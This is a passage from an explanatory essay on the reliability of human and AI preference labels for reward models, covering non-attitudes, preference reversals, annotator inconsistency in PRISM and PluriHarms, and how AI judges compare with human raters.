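The meaning of the instability is less clear, because a public in which everyone has an opinion could produce the same numbers. If each person favours one side but reports it only 77% of the time, the chance of two matching answers is again 65% ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2$), however far apart the interviews are. With two options and opinion evenly divided, even three interviews cannot distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that 47.5% of people will take the same side every time. A fourth interview would help, because Converse's model predicts that 26% of people will split their answers two against two, while the alternative predicts 18%.

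*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same survey to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had real attitudes. It argues in part that changes in a person's responses over time don't necessarily mean the attitude is absent or random.

The comparison with preference feedback also has limits, because an annotator has both answers on the screen, and choosing between them is usually easier than forming a view on electricity policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect non-attitudes mainly when the content gives an annotator little to judge or the question is abstract and unfamiliar.

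### Preferences formed in the act of answering

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price they would accept for each bet.

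| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot five times out of six. They almost never chose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough, which favors the long shot because its prize is bigger. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more.

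They also tested whether random error could explain the reversals. Suppose a share $p$ of the students' true preferences favour the safe bet, and independent errors reverse some of the choices and some of the prices. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the four cells of the table, reading across the top row and then the bottom, the unknown error rates cancel out and leave

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}.$$

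The right-hand side is about 0.29 in the table, but $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, so random error alone cannot produce these results, however common it is.

The reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and asked them to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so when they saw how someone could use their answers to take their winnings. The other two insisted that both answers were right. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

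Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded from such studies that people often construct preferences when asked for them, rather than merely revealing them. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if two equally good ways of asking for them produce different rankings of the options.

The gambling study found a conflict between choices and prices, though Ghafouri and colleagues cite it as a conflict between choices and numerical ratings. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, people's ratings of how attractive a bet is depend mainly on the probabilities, as their choices do. The study is therefore good evidence that how people are asked can change which of two options they rank higher, but a poor precedent for the conflict between ratings and comparisons of a model's answers.

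A closer precedent is that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge options together or separately. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews this effect. An economics blog post, Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), gives the example of two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and in like-new condition. People who see only the like-new dictionary value it more highly than people who see only the torn one value theirs. People who see both prefer the one with more entries.

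Hsee (1996) attributes such reversals to one of the features being hard to judge on its own. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. On this account, buyers may have wanted more entries all along but been unable to tell whether a dictionary had many, so a reversal between formats doesn't prove that they had no preference. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 likewise detected real differences when it compared answers that it had rated equally.

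Researchers could adapt the gambling test to language models. In the human data from Bansal and colleagues, reversals were about equally common in both directions, but the answers were numbered arbitrarily, so this means little. If the researchers had instead labelled the answers in each pair as longer or shorter, or as confident or cautious, they could have checked whether comparisons favoured one kind and ratings the other. If most reversals went the same way, that would suggest that the format changes what people pay attention to. Roughly equal numbers in both directions would fit noise better, at least for that feature.

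### One greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

For direct evidence about preference feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues turned to PRISM, whose participants scored answers from 1 to 100. Some participants typed the same message more than once and got the same reply from the same model. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases into their four types:

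| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

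They argue that no preference about a polite greeting could justify scores of both 10 and 100. But the answer about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

The greeting example doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers picked all 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a sample of contradictions, not of PRISM as a whole. They don't report how many people gave an identical exchange roughly the same score twice.

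The sorting also depended on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes, and they count this in favour of their scheme. But they took the type of content into account when sorting, so the sorting method itself partly produced the match. They accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. The scale may also explain some of the scores. A person might give a greeting 50 because it is nothing special, and 100 next time because nothing is wrong with it. That would be a failure of the scale, which better instructions could fix. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

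Their broader estimates include some cases that may not be inconsistent. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding) and treated prompts with close enough embeddings as similar. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar exchanges (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Of those 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of the 135 also had identical answers. The other 70 had different answers to the same prompt, and those answers may well deserve different scores. A wider search in the paper's appendix, with the same similarity threshold, gives a rate of 55%. These rates differ so much that neither is a safe estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

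### Two wordings of the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how wording affects ratings with PluriHarms, a collection in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Because no two prompts were identical, they lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, which produced seven pairs. They judged that three of these pairs were the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings on those three, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

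| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference, in which the annotator reacted to technical vocabulary rather than to the request.

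The averages suggest that the pairs show different things. If certain words alarm people, most ratings should move in the same direction, as they did with the reactor prompts, where the average fell by 15 points. But those two prompts may not be equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms, while the other describes maximising power output, which could sound more like ordinary engineering even though it also involves suppressing the automatic shutdown. With the app prompts, more than a fifth of people changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the changes cancelled out and the average hardly moved. That looks more like unstable individual ratings than a shared reaction to the wording.

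Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so the 16.7% includes any change that would have occurred without rewording, and there is no baseline to subtract. The researchers also ran a small survey with reworded prompts. About 13% of participants changed a rating by at least 15 points, but that is only two of 15 people.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The practical case for the fourth view rests on whether unreliable labels change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The figure depends on an unusual definition of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

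$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of the person's ratings, picked at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. Most people's average ratios were below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with an annotator's average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive, rather than just adding neutral noise.

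A simpler explanation, which doesn't require unstable ratings, is that the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, and some prompts about self-harm are much worse than others. Someone who rates the mild ones 20 and the serious ones 90 will usually have a higher ratio and a lower average than someone who rates them all 90. Both people might give the same ratings a week later. If so, the filter removes annotators who draw finer distinctions, and their disagreement with the others is the kind that should be kept according to the third view.

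The headline figures probably also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 (11%) changed verdict when the five came only from the consistent half instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when they came only from the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% appears to add the two counts together (28 of 150 is 18.7%). Removing half the annotators at random would also change the verdicts on prompts close to the threshold, but the paper doesn't report how many.

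Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, and that the ratio varied more between themes than between people. Screening annotators by background would therefore do little to improve the labels. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting the labels would produce a better reward model.

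### Richer noise models and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss two objections that, if correct, would make their four types unnecessary. One is that a developer could estimate all this unreliability with existing statistical tools, without asking what causes it, because a Bradley-Terry model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator and effects for each prompt.

They reply that the four types need different treatments, and that a developer cannot tell from a single error rate which treatment to use. A constructed preference gives some information about values as long as the wording stays the same, but a label from someone with no preference gives none. They also argue that ordinary noise models cannot easily handle errors that lean towards permissiveness.

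The second part of the reply is weak, since a model can give each annotator parameters for both leniency and reliability. The first part is stronger but doesn't rule out a statistical solution. Converse's model was a noise model with a separate class for people who had no opinion. It needed repeated answers from the same people, which most preference datasets lack. A richer model fitted to only one label from each person on each pair would still depend on an assumption about how those people would have answered if asked again.

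The other objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that contradictions persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that the contradictions vary with wording and content. But they give no separate figures for those people. The link with content doesn't rule out inattention either, because attention is likely to drift on greetings and thanks, where they found most of their non-attitudes, and people who pass attention checks may still answer those items carelessly.

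For greetings, the dispute hardly affects what a developer should do, since neither an inattentive click nor a non-attitude is worth training on. It matters more for the Kanye West answer. If the annotator was careless, better pay or closer supervision might produce a stable score. But if the annotator was weighing balance against evasiveness and decided differently each time, more careful reading might not help, and it would make more sense to ask about the two qualities separately.

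### Separating disagreement from instability

Asking the same people again provides a direct test. Let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ picks answer A, and let $m$ be the average of these chances across people. Two independent verdicts from one person match with an average probability of $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2]$. Verdicts from two different people match with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

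$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p_i).$$

The difference is zero if everyone has the same chance of picking A, and it grows as people's stable preferences move apart. Consider two groups of annotators who both split evenly between A and B:

| | Half always pick A, half always pick B | Everyone picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overall vote | 50–50 | 50–50 |
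| Bradley-Terry gap | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with oneself | 100% | 50% |
| Agreement with others | 50% | 50% |

A reward model fitted to the votes treats these two groups identically, although the third view describes one and the fourth describes the other. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 each have several people's verdicts on a pair, but Zhang and colleagues had no second verdict from the same person. The 39% and 24% could therefore contain any mixture of real disagreement and unsettled preferences.

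Such a test need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't simply remember their answers. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person to judge individual reliability, and 5% would often give fewer. It would give roughly eleven repeats for each MultiPref annotator, who labelled about 225 pairs, and four for each HelpSteer2 annotator, who labelled about 75. With so few repeats, a developer could estimate how stable the labels are across the whole dataset, but could not safely decide whom to exclude.

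Asking the same question a few times also cannot distinguish someone with no preference from someone with a weak one, as Converse's survey shows. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. An "unsure" option would help to identify people with no view, who otherwise have to make one up. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers count how often annotators choose this option, since frequent use may mean the question is unclear.

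Asking annotators the same question again cannot detect a stable difference in how they understand it. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same verdict every time, so the test would count their split as real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this difference as a fault in the question, which developers should find by interviewing annotators or checking whether groups use the same item differently.

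Asking about each quality separately would show what annotators disagree about. Suppose a student tells a language model about failing an exam, and one answer offers a study plan while the other offers comfort. If two annotators choose different answers but agree that the first is more informative and the second more supportive, they differ only over what "helpful" means or which quality matters more. Defining "helpful" as "informative" would make their labels agree, but it would not tell the developer which answer the student wanted or change an annotator's own preference for comfort.

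Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested the inference on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer on three criteria. The researchers compared how strongly scores correlated between two AI judges, between two people, and between an AI judge and a person.

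These three figures allow a simple check of the noise view. Suppose every score is the same underlying quality plus an independent error. Then the correlation between a judge and a person should be

$$r_{\text{judge, person}} = \sqrt{r_{\text{judge, judge}} \times r_{\text{person, person}}}.$$

The last column applies this formula to their results.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Expected from noise alone |
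|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On the first two criteria, AI judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but the judges agreed with people much less than they would have if noise were the only source of disagreement. At least one group must share something that the other doesn't, but the correlations can't show which group is right.

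Mukherjee and colleagues say the result was better for task quality because it was the only criterion with a checkable answer. This is hard to confirm with only one such criterion. They also class hallucinations as subjective, although whether an answer contains a false statement is often a matter of fact. The gap between the AI judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

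They also examined whether a larger panel of judges would close the gap. They report each correlation as an angle whose cosine is the size of the correlation. I have converted their average angles back to correlations here.

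## Whether AI labels can stand in for human ones

The four views lead to different advice on replacing human annotators with AI judges. If inconsistency is mostly noise, a cheaper and more consistent annotator is an improvement. If much of it is bias, an AI judge may replace many people's differing errors with a single error repeated in every label. If people want different things, a judge that always gives the same verdict hides their disagreement.

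Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but wrong on 40 pairs. Suppose also that people pick the better answer 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two people agree on only 58% of pairs ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), but a majority vote of three is right on 78% and a majority vote of nine on 90%. Asking the length judge nine times still gives 60% accuracy, because it picks the same answer each time.

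Statisticians call the scatter variance and the constant lean bias. For the average of $n$ independent ratings of the same answer,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}.$$

More labels reduce only the second term, and a judge's consistency with itself reveals nothing about the first.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that two AI judges scored answers consistently but agreed only weakly with people. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave 300 answers a score out of 100, three times. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen on 92.3%. Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the average of nine people's scores, and Qwen's had a correlation of 0.340. On average, Llama scored answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen 10 points higher. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly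 with each other (0.531) than with people's.

The judges' agreement with people varied by task. Qwen's correlation with human ratings was 0.68 on factual questions, 0.51 on mathematics and 0.13 on writing, while Llama's was 0.59, 0.03 and 0.16. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' poor results. The setting may not be typical, though, because the judges are small models, a tiny version of GPT-2 wrote all the answers, and such high agreement among people is unusual for ratings of this kind.

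### Agreement rates and their baselines

An agreement rate between an AI judge and people means little without the rate at which people agree with each other. In the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5% against the majority of three workers, close to a fourth worker's 62.7%. These similar scores don't establish parity, because an annotator got half a point for calling a tie when the majority named a winner. The majority called about 31% of pairs equal, so an annotator who always answered "equal" would have scored about 65%, more than either.

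GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings differed from the average of three workers' ratings by 0.9 points, compared with 1.08 for the fourth worker. This may only be because the model rarely gave scores other than 5 or 6. A rater who stays near the middle of the usual range can avoid large errors even without distinguishing good answers from bad.

The best-known figure in favour of AI judges comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The people were 58 expert annotators, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. These are the results for the first question of each MT-Bench conversation:

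| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Votes without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The second row leaves out about a third of the votes, including those on every pair where GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, so GPT-4's inconsistency doesn't lower the 85% agreement rate. GPT-4 is on par with people in both rows, but the 85% covers only pairs on which both sides had a clear preference. Even among these, agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality.

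An AI judge can agree with people less often when it rarely calls ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on, and called only 4.25% of the pairs ties. It picked the user's winner 2,298 times and the loser 1,102 times, which is 68% agreement where both named a winner. In 2023, GPT-4 had reached 87% on Arena votes without ties. GPT-4.1 is probably not a worse judge, because it picked winners in close pairs that the earlier method would have set aside, and the models in the Arena may also have been closer in quality.

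On narrow tasks, some AI judges match people well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested whether AI judges grade the accuracy of answers as people do. People had an average kappa of 0.801, and the judges it classed as human-like had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and an AI judge decided whether a response broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with people on 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Its kappa with them was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between two people. In both tasks the annotator answers a definite question, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better answer.

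Judges did worse on three software tasks in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026): rating code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) and the readability of code. For a fair baseline, the researchers compared each person's ratings with the median of the other people's ratings. They then compared each judge with the median of all the people. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but penalizes small differences on a scale less than large ones. "Earlier judge" is the best judge from each task's original study.

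| Rated quality | Held-out person | Earlier judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summary: covers the content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summary: covers the content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

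The three newer models fell short of the held-out person in every row and did not consistently beat the earlier judges, which ran on versions of GPT-4 and Mistral Large. Alpha drops when a judge is stricter or more lenient than people, even if it ranks the answers the same way, so part of the shortfall may be a difference in scale. The researchers also reused prompts written for the earlier judges. CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents negotiate a score, did much better on readability, reaching 0.52 with GPT-5.4-mini, but it fell well below people on most other criteria.

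There is less evidence on annotators' expertise. GPT-4 agreed with Zheng and colleagues' experts about as often as with ordinary Arena users (85% and 87%, excluding ties), but the two groups judged different questions, and the Arena users had written their own. In specialist fields, developers may have no expert labels. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared judges for an AI dental hygiene coach before any expert had graded its answers. They acknowledge that their checks can only narrow the choice of judges, since judges may agree because they share a bias.

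### Agreement among AI judges

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between judges as evidence that their scores are right. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites 89.4% average agreement among three judges on answer accuracy as a sign of reliability. This inference is fairly safe because accuracy is a narrow question and earlier work had checked similar prompts against human judgments, but it would be much less safe for helpfulness or tone.

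In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested the inference on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer on three criteria. The researchers compared how closely the scores correlated between two AI judges, between two people, and between an AI judge and a person.

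These figures allow a simple check of the noise view. Suppose every score is the same underlying quality plus an independent error. Then the correlation between a judge and a person should be

$$r_{\text{judge, person}} = \sqrt{r_{\text{judge, judge}} \times r_{\text{person, person}}}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to their results.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Expected from noise alone |
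|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On the first two criteria, AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less than they would if noise were the only cause of disagreement. One group must share something that the other doesn't, and the correlations can't show which group is right.

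Mukherjee and colleagues link the better result for task quality to the fact that it was the only criterion with a checkable answer, but this is hard to confirm with only one such criterion. They also class hallucinations as subjective, although whether an answer contains a false statement is often a matter of fact. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

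A larger panel of judges helped, but only up to a point. The researchers express each correlation as an angle whose cosine is the size of the correlation. Turning their average angles back into correlations gives these approximate figures for agreement with the mean of two people:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges, averaged | Unlimited judges (projected) | A third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
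| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges, however large, would reach the human level on the first two criteria. For hallucinations the projected shortfall is about 0.01, and a projection from five judges is too imprecise to show whether so small a difference is real. But the table compares a panel of judges with one person, and averaging several people would raise the human figure too.

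### Features that affect people and judges differently

Length and other surface features can lead an AI judge to prefer the worse answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 open models on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark whose designers made the worse answer look better on the surface. After averaging over both orders of the answers, the judges matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. A rule that always picked the shorter answer scored 79.9%. On the easy part of the benchmark, the median judge reached 89%. Because the adversarial pairs were designed to mislead, these results don't measure how often surface features outweigh quality in ordinary data.

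Padding also affects some models more than others. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by restating the items of a list. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. In Tiwari's data, length had little to do with the disagreement. People scored longer answers slightly higher (a correlation of 0.16) and Qwen scored them slightly lower (−0.11), but adjusting for length hardly changed either judge's agreement with people.

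In the health questions that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, the examples where AI judges and people disagreed involved access to healthcare, affordability, unnecessary treatment and emotional framing. They disagreed less about factual recall and shared cultural knowledge. These are illustrations rather than counts, but they suggest that AI judges may miss what matters to someone who has to act on the advice.

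A bias is harder to detect when people and AI judges share it. Hosking and colleagues found that people overlook errors in assertive answers, and Tripathi and colleagues found that AI judges also favour assertiveness. This shared bias raises agreement between people and the judge, so validating the judge against human labels would make it look more reliable.

### Policies trained on each kind of label

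Developers care whether AI and human labels agree mainly because the labels affect the trained model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained policies on human labels and on AI labels and had people evaluate both. Google's PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels, and the policy was a much smaller PaLM 2 model. The win rates below are against the same policy before reinforcement learning.

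| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries: win rate adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human labels, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human labels, helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |

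In head-to-head comparisons of summaries and helpful answers, people had no significant preference between the policy trained with AI labels and the one trained with human labels. This is the best evidence for replacing human labels with AI ones, which also cost less than a tenth as much. The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately, yet the policies did about as well. On the noise view, this is because many of the extra errors fell on pairs where either choice was acceptable.

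Results with an even weaker judge support that reading. When the small PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of summaries, its labels matched people's on only 62.7% of pairs, and on 56% of pairs it favoured the same position after the summaries were swapped. The policy trained on these labels still had a win rate of 68%. Lee and colleagues trained on the average of the judge's probabilities over both orders. When swapping the summaries changed which one the judge preferred, the label was therefore often near 50–50, which has little effect on training.

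Much of the gain in summaries came from length under either kind of label, as the adjusted figures show. The share of harmless answers doesn't measure helpfulness, so a policy could raise it by refusing more. The researchers also compare the judge's 78% agreement with human labels to the 73–77% agreement among people, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

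Both the judge and the policies date from 2023. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the use of AI feedback has since expanded from comparison labels to evaluation and to rewards based on written lists of criteria. Replacing human labelers may matter more for a current policy than it did for Lee and colleagues' small one, because when most answers are already good, more of the choices depend on taste, where AI judges and people agree least.

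### Dividing the work between people and judges

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on the human and AI labels together, but simply adding the AI labels brought no benefit. The resulting policy won 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

Choosing which pairs people label seems to work better. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform for any division of pairs between people and an AI judge, then picked the division with the best prediction. On MultiPref, where each of about 10,000 pairs has both kinds of label, this mixture gave a better reward model than either source alone. The method also worked on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on certain prompts, such as those with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests.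 The study compared reward models, and the policies trained with them might differ less.

Sometimes the AI judge gets the difficult cases instead. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward model trained on human preferences. This model takes little compute to run but is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. When it is uncertain, the method consults a stronger judge that takes more compute. People could not easily fill this role, because the policy produces new answers throughout training that need scores immediately.

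A small set of human labels can also improve a large set of AI labels. Mukherjee and colleagues showed an AI judge some human-rated examples before asking it to score health answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.184 with human scores, compared with an average of 0.081 for three models without this training. That is still low, and they tried the method on only one family of models.

Mukherjee and Sitaram left the AI judges unchanged and trained a small classifier on their internal activity, using human labels. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the classifier agreed with people 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges themselves. Part of the gain came from learning that shorter answers win on that benchmark. With length and other surface features removed, agreement was 68.6%. On pairs less affected by length, the gains were much smaller, and on one benchmark they were indistinguishable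 from zero. With enough human labels, a developer can also estimate a judge's average bias and adjust a win rate for it, but this doesn't correct the individual labels.

### When people themselves split

All these methods need a human answer as a target, but many pairs have no single human answer. If 60 people in 100 prefer A, a judge that always picks the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time, and two randomly chosen people will agree only about 52% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the popular choice. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time, but this does not show that GPT-4 has better judgement than a person.

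The same judge would also change what a reward model learns. A reward model trained on the 60–40 vote would score A only slightly above B, while one trained on the labels of a judge that picks A every time would score A far above B. Although the judge agrees perfectly with the majority, its labels don't record that 40 people preferred B. A developer could keep the split by training on the judge's probabilities, but only if they matched the human vote, which a high rate of agreement with the majority does not show.

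He and colleagues found another problem with comparing AI and human raters on disputed items. When all three raters gave a code summary different scores for content, their agreement with each other was close to zero. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was between 0.41 and 0.45, so it appeared to match the consensus better than people did. The researchers then treated one of the raters as the judge and called a summary disputed if the other two disagreed. That rater had an apparent lead of 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters look unreliable, so any other rater, human or AI, looks better by comparison.

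Comparing an AI with the median human score can also make it look more reliable than a person, because a median is steadier than one person's score. On the half of the commit messages where people disagreed most about how well they explained the change, GPT-4's agreement with the median had an alpha of 0.63, while people's agreement with each other had an alpha of 0.40. But when one person was held out and compared with the median of the rest, alpha was 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's.

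High agreement, when compared with a matched baseline, can show that an AI judge would do about as well as one more annotator of the same kind on the same task, but not that the annotators were right. When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have yielded to a confident explanation. An independent check could show which happened for factual claims, but on matters of taste the majority shows only what most of these annotators liked.

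## What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, but the resulting policies performed about equally well. Some label errors therefore do little harm to a policy. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are more dangerous, because a reward model learns them along with the annotators' real preferences.

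### Random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B with probability $p$, but a random slip reverses each label with probability $e$, whatever the two answers are. The label then favours A with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as the flip rate $e$ is below 50%, the answer that would win most of the labels without flips still wins most of them, but its lead shrinks. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 2 means A wins 88% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, A wins only 73% of them, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.

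| True gap | Gap with 20% flips | Gap with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

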